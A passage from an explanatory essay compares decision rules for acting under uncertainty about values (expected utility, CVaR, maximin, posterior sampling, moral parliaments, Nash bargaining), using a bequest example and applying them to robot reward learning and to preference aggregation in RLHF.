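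In the second experiment, an agent watched one demonstration on a grid of red and white squares. The demonstrator avoided red, but the demonstration didn't show how bad red was or what to do in the top right corner, where a short cut crossed red squares. The policy for the mean reward took the short cut. When λ was small, the CVaR policy based on regret, which compares performance with the demonstrator's, avoided red entirely. The CVaR policy based on utility, or total reward, still crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long detour would cross many of them. The choice between utility and regret can therefore matter as much as the degree of caution.

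Both versions had a better expected return and better worst cases than two earlier methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL. LPAL plans for an adversarial reward function regardless of how likely that function is. Brown and colleagues tested the mean-reward policy (the case λ = 1) but no MAP policy. They scored the policies over the posterior itself, so the results show that the method achieves its stated aim, but not that the posterior was right.

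In 2021, Javed and colleagues tested the same blend against a true reward in larger simulations. They compared it with planning for the posterior mean and with planning for the single reward function that best fitted people's comparisons, which is the MAP estimate if the prior is flat.

| Task and measure | Best-fitting reward | Mean reward | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
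| Collecting rubbish: steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain area | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish robot had learned from only three comparisons. These showed that good demonstrations stayed in the white area and picked up rubbish, but not which of the two mattered. The mean reward gave about equal weight to both, so the robot could score well by staying in the white area and doing little. The cautious robot was more active, because staying there was worth nothing or less under some of the plausible reward functions, and it had to collect rubbish to do well under those too.

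These are favourable comparisons. Javed and colleagues reported the blend's results on the rubbish task for the best value of λ, 0.8, which is closer to expected utility than to pure caution. For the robot arm, they trained each method only three times, and the gap between 94.5 and 102.0 is small compared with the variation between runs. In another task, a robot could cross rough ground that was favourable on average but had a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. The policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 in both expected return and CVaR, because training became unstable when it concentrated on so few reward functions.

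Computing the posterior was long the main obstacle to cautious planning on this scale. In an Atari game, drawing one sample with the standard method took more than ten hours of training. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used rankings of demonstrations to avoid solving the game for each sample, and drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Javed and colleagues used a posterior of this kind in their tests with demonstrations.

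Bajgar and colleagues (2026) infer a posterior directly from images and derive both average and cautious policies from it. They approximate the posterior with Gaussian distributions, which fix the shape of the tails in advance. This is a difficulty for CVaR, which depends on the tails more than an average does. The researchers also recommend training on situations the expert never visited, because the posterior is fitted only where there is data, and a cautious policy depends most on the uncertainty elsewhere.

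*UBP2* (2026) suggests that crude forms of caution can hurt performance. Its agent learns from preferences and, while learning, favours plans whose value is uncertain. In one test, the researchers reversed this at the end of training and penalised uncertain plans. Average success on four simulated robot tasks fell from 86 to 51 per cent, from 90 to 86, from 36 to 6 and from 78 to 31. The figures are noisy, with some standard errors above 20 points. The paper suggests that its measure of uncertainty is better at identifying plans worth exploring than dangerous ones. A good plan may be unfamiliar only because the agent has not tried it.

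*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that is cautious about chance but optimistic about values. The agent keeps a set of reward functions that fit the feedback, picks the most favourable one together with a policy, and maximises CVaR over the chance outcomes under that reward. Optimism makes sense while the agent is still collecting preferences and can discover its mistakes, but a trustee with only one bequest doesn't have that opportunity.

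### Objections to planning for the worst

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which hypotheses the trustee includes. If the trustee excludes h3, the lowest utility of medical research rises to 7, and maximin and minimax regret both select it. If h3 is included, they select the mixed fund, whether h3 has a probability of 0.2 or one in a million. Dropping only the least probable hypotheses before applying a worst-case rule can exclude absurd ones, but the decision then depends on the cutoff. These rules are less sensitive than the MAP rule to how hypotheses are divided, since splitting h1 into two versions with the same utilities changes neither the worst cases nor CVaR.

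An absurd hypothesis can also make maximin unable to distinguish between the options. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the client hated all public giving, so that every option is worth −100. All four then have the same minimum. Minimax regret still selects the mixed fund, because no option involves any regret under the new reading. CVaR at 20 per cent hardly changes. But CVaR only helps if the stakes are moderate, because it multiplies the weight of the worst hypotheses by 1/q, which is five here. If a reading with a probability of 0.1 per cent made the mixed fund worth −10,000, the fund's expected utility would fall to about −5 and its CVaR to about −45. CVaR is therefore more vulnerable to fanaticism than the expected-utility rule, at least where the extreme stakes are losses.

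Ignoring probabilities is hardest to defend when the evidence is good. If h1 has a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the museum has an expected utility of 9.7, yet maximin and minimax regret still select the mixed fund, which is worth 5. CVaR at 20 per cent would select the museum, which scores 8.7 on that measure. Brown and Niekum make the same criticism of worst-case guarantees for robots. The guarantee they examine assumes that the demonstrator cared only about the feature on which robot and demonstrator differ most, even if the demonstrations make that very improbable. The usual defence of worst-case rules, that they suit people who have no probabilities they trust, doesn't apply to a trustee with a posterior.

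Caution may also lead to doing nothing. Suppose the trustee can only choose between the mixed fund, which is worth −1 under h4 and 5 otherwise, and leaving the money in the bank, which is worth 0 under every reading. A trustee using maximin would leave the money in the bank. A trustee using minimax regret would choose the fund, because its regret is at most 1, while the bank's is 5 under three readings. The fund is also the better choice by CVaR at 20 per cent, with a score of 2 against the bank's 0.

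In planning for robots, this problem depends partly on what is given a value of zero under every reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the starting position, which makes a robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. They got better results by using the robot's typical behaviour in training, so that the robot fell back on that behaviour instead of stopping.

Another reply is that a cautious agent should ask. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that acts on the MAP reward but uses the rest of the posterior to decide when to seek help:

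1. For each situation, the robot calculates how much value its current policy might lose there, at a stated level of risk.
2. It asks for a demonstration where that loss is greatest.
3. It updates the posterior and works out a new policy.
4. It stops asking when the greatest loss falls below a safety threshold.

In simulated grids of 64 squares, this method reduced losses faster than asking wherever the best action was most uncertain. In one example, every route from some positions crossed a blue square, so the robot asked for help next to a yellow one instead. The method assumes that someone is available to answer, which the trustee can't count on.

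### Caution and doubt about the posterior

A trustee who fully trusts the posterior can still choose the mixed fund, giving up 1.4 of expected utility to avoid a known one-in-five risk. A trustee can also choose it because h3's probability of 0.2 might be far too low. CVaR suits both reasons, because it also equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution that gives each hypothesis at most 1/q times its posterior probability. When q is 20 per cent, h3 can have a probability of 1, which lowers the expected utility of medical research to 1, the figure in the table.

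*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) finds a similar equivalence in a formula that covers several of the penalties for uncertain reward models used with language models:

cautious value = −t × log [average over the posterior of exp(−utility / t)]

The paper derives the cautious value both from a Bayesian posterior and by looking for the worst distribution, subject to a penalty for moving away from the stated one. If utility has a Gaussian distribution, the cautious value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. In the bequest example, medical research has a cautious value of about 6.0 when t = 10 and 3.9 when t = 2, so the mixed fund is the better choice only when t = 2.

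The formulas are the same whether or not the trustee trusts the posterior, but the reasons for choosing q or t differ. If the trustee trusts it, q expresses an attitude to risk, and rereading the letters gives no reason to change q. If the trustee doubts it, q should reflect how wrong the probabilities could be, and better evidence should bring q closer to 1.

Caution is also a poor response to an error whose direction is known. If the trustee finds that they habitually underrate readings like h3, and that h3's probability should be 0.3, they should correct the posterior. When the other probabilities are reduced in proportion, the reserve has the highest expected utility, about 6.0, compared with 5.7 for medical research and 5.0 for the mixed fund.

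No version of CVaR protects against a hypothesis that is missing from the list, because CVaR only reweights the hypotheses that are on it. In the lava experiment, the robot was safe because some of the possible reward functions penalised lava, even though Alice had never thought of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the ground were described differently, for example by its colour values, there might be no reward function on the list close to the true one. If none of the listed reward functions penalises lava, the robot can drive into it even when it plans for the worst case on the list.

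## Is a lottery over values fair, and can a compromise do better?

In the club, each reading of the letters becomes a group of members who actually hold the values it describes. The table shows what a member of each group can expect from each rule, with the group's size in brackets.

| Rule | Use of the money | h1 (40) | h2 (30) | h3 (20) | h4 (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | museum | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.8 |
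| Most-probably-best | reserve | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Expected utility | medical research | 7 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Maximin | mixed fund | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Full sampling | lottery: museum 40%, reserve 50%, research 10% | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 5.26 |
| Truncated sampling, k = 2 | lottery: museum 57%, reserve 43% | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 0 | 5.06 |

Under the MAP rule, the largest group is certain to get its favourite. Full sampling spreads the prospects more evenly, but the ten members who hold h4 can still expect only 1.0. They do far better under the expected-utility rule, but only because medical research happens to be a strong second choice for the two largest groups. Full sampling gives the ten a one-in-ten chance of getting their favourite however much the other 90 dislike it, while truncated sampling removes that chance.

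### What makes a lottery fair

In standard utility theory, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* recounts an objection that the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, most of us think that tossing a coin is better than just giving it to one of them, because the coin toss is fair.

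The philosopher John Broome explains this with a theory of claims. In his sense, a person has a claim to a good when others have a duty, owed to that person, to provide it. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, a lottery is only partly fair, because both get the same chance but only one gets the good. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but is usually too wasteful, so Broome regards the lottery as second best.

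By this standard, the club's fairest choice may be the mixed fund, which gives every member 5 and wastes little. The case for a lottery is stronger when no such option exists.

It is also unclear why the chances should be proportional to the size of each group. If the club draws a member's name from a hat and follows that member's wishes, every member has the same chance of deciding, but not the same chance of getting their favourite. That chance is 0.4 for those who hold h1, 0.5 for h2 and h3, and 0.1 for h4. To equalise it, the club could give the museum, the reserve and medical research a one-in-three chance each. The four groups would then expect 6.0, 6.0, 5.0 and 3.3. Both the average, 5.5, and the smallest group's figure are higher than under proportional chances.

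However, a single member who favours a fourth option would then get as large a chance as the 40 museum lovers. Proportional chances avoid this and suit a club whose members have equal claims to a say in the decision, while equal chances suit one whose members have equal claims to the result.

For claims of unequal strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, and your claim is about a thousand times stronger. A weighted lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, but Hooker thinks it would be completely fair simply to give it to you. Piller agrees when claims are very unequal, and argues that Broome's theory implies the same, because the outcome would be so unfair if the much weaker claim won. He still favours a weighted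 lottery when claims are nearly equal, such as when one of two colleagues has done slightly more work and only one can go home early.

### Honest answers

A random draw also gives members no reason to lie. A member's answer matters only if the club draws her name, and then she gets what she asked for, so she should name her real favourite. Averaging utilities can reward lying. If the 30 members who hold h2 claimed that medical research was worth 0 to them instead of 8, the average for research would fall from 6.4 to 4.0, and the club would fund the reserve, which they prefer.

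Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that very few voting rules are immune to misreporting. Suppose there are at least three options, nobody can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, and the rule never selects an option if everyone prefers some other one. The rule must then be a random dictatorship, which draws a member with fixed probabilities and adopts her first choice. If it also treats all members alike, each option's chance of being adopted equals the share of members who rank it first.

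### Can a hypothesis have a claim?

Neither argument applies directly to the trustee. The reading h4 is not a person to whom the trustee owes anything. It also doesn't fill in a ballot, so it can't lie. If h4 is false and the trustee never acts on it, nobody loses anything.

One reply is that doubt about values is similar enough to disagreement that the same methods apply. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that someone unsure which moral theory is true should look for the best compromise between the theories instead of the best gamble. They take the comparison between moral uncertainty and group decisions from MacAskill. The approach is appealing for moral theories but less so for the client, who had one set of values and no reason to want a compromise between it and three mistaken readings of her letters.

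A trustee with many clients is in a different position. Suppose 100 clients leave similar letters, and the probabilities are accurate. About ten of them hold h4, and a trustee who always funds the museum gives all ten nothing. These are real people who could complain that the policy never serves people like them. But each client's money is separate, so the trustee doesn't have to disappoint one client to please another. Before anyone knew which values each client held, every client would expect to do better with medical research, which averages 6.4, than with a draw, which averages 5.26. The ten clients' complaint is a reason to look for a better policy than the MAP rule, but it doesn't show that the better policy is a lottery.

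There may also be real claimants behind a moral theory. If someone is unsure whether animals matter and ignores the theory on which they matter, the animals stand to suffer.

### Calibrated fairness

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness by probabilities of being best. In its example, an employer repeatedly hires a candidate from one of several groups without knowing how quality is distributed within each group. An earlier standard of fairness required only that the employer never favour a group that was worse on average. Under that standard, the employer could always hire from a group that was very slightly better on average, even if many of the best candidates came from the other groups.

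Under calibrated fairness, an employer selects each group with the probability that its candidate is the best one in that round. Suppose candidates from the first group always have a quality of 1, while those from the second have a quality of 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The first group has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8, but the employer hires from it only 60 per cent of the time. The average quality of those hired is then 0.92, so the employer loses an average of 0.08 every round compared with always hiring from the first group.

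Thompson sampling nearly meets this definition. It chooses each group with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the group has the highest average quality, so with enough data it would hire only from the first group. Liu and colleagues add a second draw. The program draws a possible quality distribution for every group, then draws a candidate's quality from each distribution, and hires from the group with the highest result. They also start with a period in which every group has the same chance of being chosen, so that later choices depend mainly on data rather than the prior.

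They measure unfairness by adding up, over all rounds, how far each group's chance of selection falls short of its calibrated chance. An employer who always hired from the first group would add 0.4 to this total each round. They show that when each candidate's quality is either 0 or 1, their method's total over T rounds with k groups is at most of order (k × T)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With eight times as many rounds, the bound on the total is four times as large and the bound on the average per round is half as large. They only sketch the proof and report no experiments.

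When the trustee samples from the posterior, they likewise choose each option with the probability that it is the best. But the employer's lottery is fair to the strong candidate from the weaker group, who would otherwise never be hired, and the bequest involves no one in that position.

### A bad draw is still a bad outcome

*Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post, proposes posterior sampling for moral theories. Someone with 1 per cent credence in Kantian ethics, 30.42 per cent in average utilitarianism and 68.58 per cent in total utilitarianism lays these shares end to end and picks a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is 31, it falls in the second share, and she follows average utilitarianism until she draws again. She might redraw when her credences change, or every day. Its author calls the method fast, simple and fair, but is not convinced by it and thinks some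 way of maximising expected choiceworthiness is probably better.

The main objection is that a lottery can make you act on an improbable theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a bystander, George, into its path. You have 90 per cent credence in a theory that forbids pushing him and 10 per cent in one that requires it. Under the sortition model, there is a one-in-ten chance that you push George to his death while being 90 per cent sure that this violates his rights, and the fairness of the draw doesn't make that any better for him. One of Kaczmarek and colleagues finds randomising plausible in this case, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

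The draw also doesn't depend on the stakes. A commenter on the post imagines a policy that is worth 5 under average utilitarianism and −100 under total utilitarianism, while doing nothing is worth 0 under both. Someone evenly divided between the theories would adopt the policy half the time. If the two scales are comparable, her average loss would be about 24, which she could avoid by doing nothing.

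### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord want to give improbable theories some influence without the risk of a bad draw. They develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, in which theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it.
2. The delegates bargain. They can trade votes on one question for votes on another, suggest new options or agree on a compromise.
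3. Each delegate casts one vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting.
4. You then carry out the option with the most votes.

The third step gives everyone a reason to bargain. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, 51 delegates for one theory could ignore the other 49. In a lottery, each vote against the majority adds a one per cent chance of an outcome the majority may dislike, so even a large majority gains by winning over a small minority. The fourth step removes the risk of an unpopular option winning by chance. Real delegates would soon notice the deception, but because these are imaginary, we can assume they don't.

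In the bequest, the delegates would at first give 50 votes to the reserve, 40 to the museum and 10 to medical research. But the delegates for h1 and h2 can do better by agreeing to vote for medical research. With the ten votes from h4, it would have 80, leaving 20 for the reserve. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with chances proportional to the votes. In that lottery, the agreement raises the expectation of h1's delegates from 5.2 to 5.8 and that of h2's from 5.8 to 8.4, but lowers that of h3's from 6.7 to 2.8. Medical research then wins the final vote, so h3's delegates actually get 1. The expected-utility rule also chooses medical research, but the delegates reach this result without anyone comparing a unit of utility under h1 with one under h2.

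When the delegates have nothing to trade, minorities lose their protection. In George's case, the delegates vote 90 to 10 against pushing him, and the majority wins, as it would with 51 votes to 49. The parliament then gives the same result as the most-probably-best rule.

### Kira's dinner in parliament

Newberry and Ord apply the method to Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 represent human welfare, 30 vertebrate welfare, 10 the welfare of all animals including clams, and 20 the ban on pork.

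They expect the parliament to choose the curry, which is not everyone's first choice but which no one strongly opposes. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, so each group has a reason to bargain for fewer votes for the dish it opposes.

However, the result depends on utilities, which the example doesn't include. Suppose the 20 who forbid pork consider the other two dishes equally good and vote for the curry. Before any deals, the pie has 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 30. The 60 opponents of pork have no reason to unite behind one dish, because the pie's chance in the expected lottery is 40 per cent whether or not they do. But the lottery never takes place, so without a deal the pie wins with the most votes.

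For the curry to win, at least 11 of the 30 vertebrate delegates have to switch from linguine. Switching would reduce Kira's enjoyment only a little, but they would still want something in return, perhaps a vote on another question.

A different deal could favour the linguine. The human-welfare delegates like the pie best and the curry least. If they rate the pie at 1, the curry at 0 and the linguine at m, they expect 0.4 + 0.3m without a deal. They could offer to vote for the linguine if the 20 who forbid pork did the same. The linguine would then have 90 votes, and the human-welfare delegates would expect 0.9m, which is better for them if m is above 2/3. Everyone would then gain except the ten who care about clams. Newberry and Ord's prediction is reasonable if the delegates can trade favours across many decisions, but it doesn't follow from a single dinner.

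### When expected utility also picks the compromise

A simpler case shows the difference between bargaining and averaging more clearly. Suppose there are two hypotheses and three options. The first option is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, written (10, 0). The others are (0, 10) and a compromise, (7, 7). If the first hypothesis has probability p, the options have expected utilities of 10p, 10(1 − p) and 7, so the expected-utility rule selects the compromise when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

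If delegates expect a proportional lottery when they make no deal, the two sides' expected payoffs without one are 10p and 10(1 − p), so both gain from the compromise in the same range of p.

If the compromise is worth only (4, 4), the expected-utility rule never selects it, because one of the extremes is always worth at least 5. Newberry and Ord consider the parliament's ability to choose such options an advantage. They think neither extreme is adequate if each is barely acceptable to one of the theories. But proportional chances voting doesn't lead to (4, 4) if the delegates maximise their expected utility. The two sides' expected utilities from the lottery add up to 10, so at least one side expects 5 or more and will refuse 4.

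Bargaining can lead to (4, 4) only if both sides would get less than 4 without an agreement (for example, nothing) and they can't agree on a lottery. If they could, both would prefer a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth (5, 5).

Bargaining has a clearer advantage when the two hypotheses' utilities are on different scales. Multiplying the utilities under the second hypothesis by ten changes the options to (10, 0), (0, 100) and (7, 70). With equal probabilities, their expected utilities are 5, 50 and 38.5, so the expected-utility rule now selects the second option instead of the compromise. The second side's delegates still prefer 70 for certain to an even chance of 100, so they make the same deal as before.

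### The Nash bargaining solution

Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates will reach. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950 for bargaining between people. For two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂, it is to choose the a with the largest

(u₁(a) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))

where d, the disagreement point, is what happens if they fail to agree, and neither party may end up worse off than at d. The product favours equal gains: gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 2 and 6 give only 12. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

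- Changing the unit or the zero of one party's utilities makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing an option that would not have been chosen makes no difference.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this to moral theories, raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence. Splitting a theory into two identical versions then has no effect, because the two exponents add up to the original one. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. An extra unit of gain therefore counts for more under a theory that has gained little, so the method tends to avoid leaving any theory with almost nothing.

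Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the solution with a flooded quarry. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. You are evenly divided between Peter Singer's view, which values a giraffe and a canary equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which in this example values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe.

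| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Coin toss between the first two | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

If the theories can't agree, a coin toss decides. Both do better by blocking neither shaft, and that is the Nash solution. If a giraffe's life is worth the same under both views, the expected-utility rule agrees. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft, which doesn't fit the number of animals saved. With those figures the Nash solution would be the same, but the expected-utility rule would narrowly favour saving the canaries.)

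With only two options, there may be nothing to negotiate. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however serious the wrong would be. Greaves also notes that the method fails if you give any credence to a theory on which all options are equally good, because that theory can never gain anything and so the product is zero for every option.

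The result of bargaining between the theories depends on how many decisions it covers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each pair below, the first number is the value under utilitarianism.

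| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the theories disagree about each, and she tosses a coin both times, for an average of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision, a bargain between the theories can follow each one on the choice that matters more under it. She then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, for 9 under both. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same problem in their parliament. Combining all the decisions of a lifetime would solve it, but nobody could do the bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest combining whatever choices a person can make at one time. That handles Jenny's case, but not one where the second choice arises unexpectedly a year later.

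The disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, is also hard to specify, because theories don't really bargain and so there is no actual outcome to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a lottery in proportion to credence, the worst result for each theory, and doing nothing. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

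### Dividing the money

If a resource can be divided, each theory can get a proportional share without a lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and say some large philanthropists appear to do something similar with billions of dollars.

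The expected-utility rule usually concentrates the money instead. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and under each theory a dollar to its own cause is worth 5 and a dollar to the other is worth 1. A dollar for deworming is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 2.6. If these values don't fall as she gives more, every dollar should go to deworming.

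To defend dividing the money, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as the owner of a share of it. Owners may spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another, and a proportional division is what happens if they make none. Deals matter when the theories would otherwise cancel each other out. In another example, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people and favours a contraception charity. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The values under the two theories are

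10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the budget equally between fertility and contraception gives zero under both hypotheses. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, which gives 3 under both. With equal credences and these units, the expected-utility rule gives the same answer.

Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the powers that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, so credences affect the deal only through the disagreement point. As a result, splitting a theory into two identical versions counts its gain twice and can change the deal.

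Greaves doubts that the wish to divide a budget supports bargaining. People also want to divide a budget when they are uncertain about facts, and bargaining would not recommend a division then. Bargaining also rates dividing the money as equal to staking all of it on a lottery with the same proportions, but people who want to divide their donations rarely want such a lottery. The expected-utility rule can also recommend a division, if each further dollar to a cause does less good than the last. For instance, if each hypothesis valued only its favourite cause, and that value grew with the logarithm of the money, the rule would divide the money exactly in proportion to the probabilities.

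Dividing the club's money proportionally gives 40 per cent to the museum, 50 per cent to the reserve and 10 per cent to medical research. If benefits are proportional to spending, the four groups are certain to get 5.2, 5.8, 6.7 and 1.0, which is what they would get on average under full sampling. The assumption fails if, for example, paying 40 per cent of the price of a new museum wing achieves nothing useful.

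The groups can also trade. If those who hold h1 and h2 both put their shares into medical research, it receives 80 per cent of the money and the reserve keeps 20 per cent. The groups then get 5.8, 8.4, 2.8 and 8.0, for an average of 6.2. That is close to the 6.4 from spending everything on medical research, and the worst-off group gets 2.8 instead of 1. The 20 members who hold h3 would still prefer no deal, since it leaves them with less than half of what they would have had without it, but the other groups can make the deal without their consent.

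## What do experiments with language models show about these rules?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences face the trustee's problem on a large scale. They collect comparisons from many people who partly disagree, and must turn these into the behaviour of one model. In RLHF, they first fit a reward model that scores every possible answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Both steps involve a choice between the rules.

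### One reward model for a divided group

Developers usually fit the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable under the Boltzmann likelihood. This point estimate equals the MAP estimate if the prior is flat. Later steps don't use the rest of the posterior.

However, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons treats everyone's answers as if one person had given them. Suppose each of the club's 100 members compares every pair of options and always picks the one she prefers, tossing a coin for ties. The best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for medical research, 0.05 for the reserve, −0.05 for the museum and −0.20 for the mixed fund. Medical research is the favourite of only ten members, but it scores highest because it wins the largest share of its comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard method can amount to a rule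 like Borda's.

The result also depends on each group's share of the answers. If the 40 museum lovers each gave twice as many answers as the other members, the museum would come first. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects that in standard RLHF a group's influence grows with its share of the data, so a minority can lose out however consistent its preferences are. When a reward model guides a system through many steps, this bias can recur at every step.

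*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) sets aside how to estimate preferences and compares ways of combining them. Its main example of a method that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences is the random dictatorship from Gibbard's theorem.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

If developers simply maximised the average score, the language model would always give the top-scoring answer. Reward models are imperfect, so some answers score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

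average score − τ × KL(new model, original model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a given question, let P₀(y) be the original model's probability of answer y, and r(y) its score. The best possible new model gives y the probability

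P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / τ) / [sum over every answer z of P₀(z) × exp(r(z) / τ)]

This is because substituting the formula into the objective gives a constant minus τ × KL(new model, P*), which is largest when the new model equals P*.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) describes the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r(y) / τ) is proportional to the likelihood that people prefer the answer. P* is then the posterior probability of an answer, given that people prefer it.

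This is a posterior over answers, whereas the trustee has a posterior over values. The formula treats a single reward function as certain, so drawing an answer from P* is different from drawing a value hypothesis and acting on it, as the club's figures show. The last three rows use the fitted scores above and assume that the original model was equally likely to name each option.

| Method | Museum | Reserve | Medical research | Mixed fund |
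|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a value hypothesis and act on it | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Draw an answer, τ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Draw an answer, τ = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Draw an answer, τ = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Drawing an answer can select the mixed fund, which is nobody's favourite. Whenever developers choose a smaller τ, P* narrows and the draw becomes more predictable, although the members are as divided as before. P* can therefore narrow without the new evidence that narrows a value posterior.

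### Preference collapse and preference matching

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that τ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent of people choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the reward model reflects these shares exactly and the original model gives the four policies equal probability, training raises each share to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.1 the power is 10, so the trained model recommends the minimum wage more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

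Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Without the penalty, even a 51 to 49 per cent split makes the model give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty and a neutral original model, the majority's answer would appear about 60 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at τ = 0.01. A biased original model distorts the result further through P₀, so even a perfect reward model would not prevent the problem.

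To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety and maximise the average of r(y) − log P(y). The model that maximises this average gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The developers fitted the reward model with the same Boltzmann formula, so the model preserves a 51 to 49 split. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other bonus that depends only on an answer's probability has this property.

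The first version of preference matching produced unreadable text. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive word is under a model, and lower is generally better. For one small model, OPT-1.3B, it was about 2,344 with this version and about 7 with standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, and that the reward model doesn't rule them out. They therefore applied matching only to text that resembles natural language. With this change, the divergence from the reward model's preferences was 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16 under standard RLHF, and 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23.

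The experiment compares a proportional lottery over answers with a much more concentrated one. It comes closer to testing fairness than any of the other three standards, but it measures distance from the reward model, not from the people who gave the comparisons. If the reward model misrepresents a group, a lottery with a perfect score would reproduce the mistake.

Slocum and colleagues keep the original model's influence but control variety separately. They split the KL penalty into a bonus for variety, with weight v, and a penalty for answers the original model finds improbable, with weight τ. The best model then gives y a probability proportional to

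P₀(y)^(τ/v) × exp(r(y) / v)

Setting v = τ gives standard training, and v = 1 gives shares proportional to people's preferences, adjusted for the original model.

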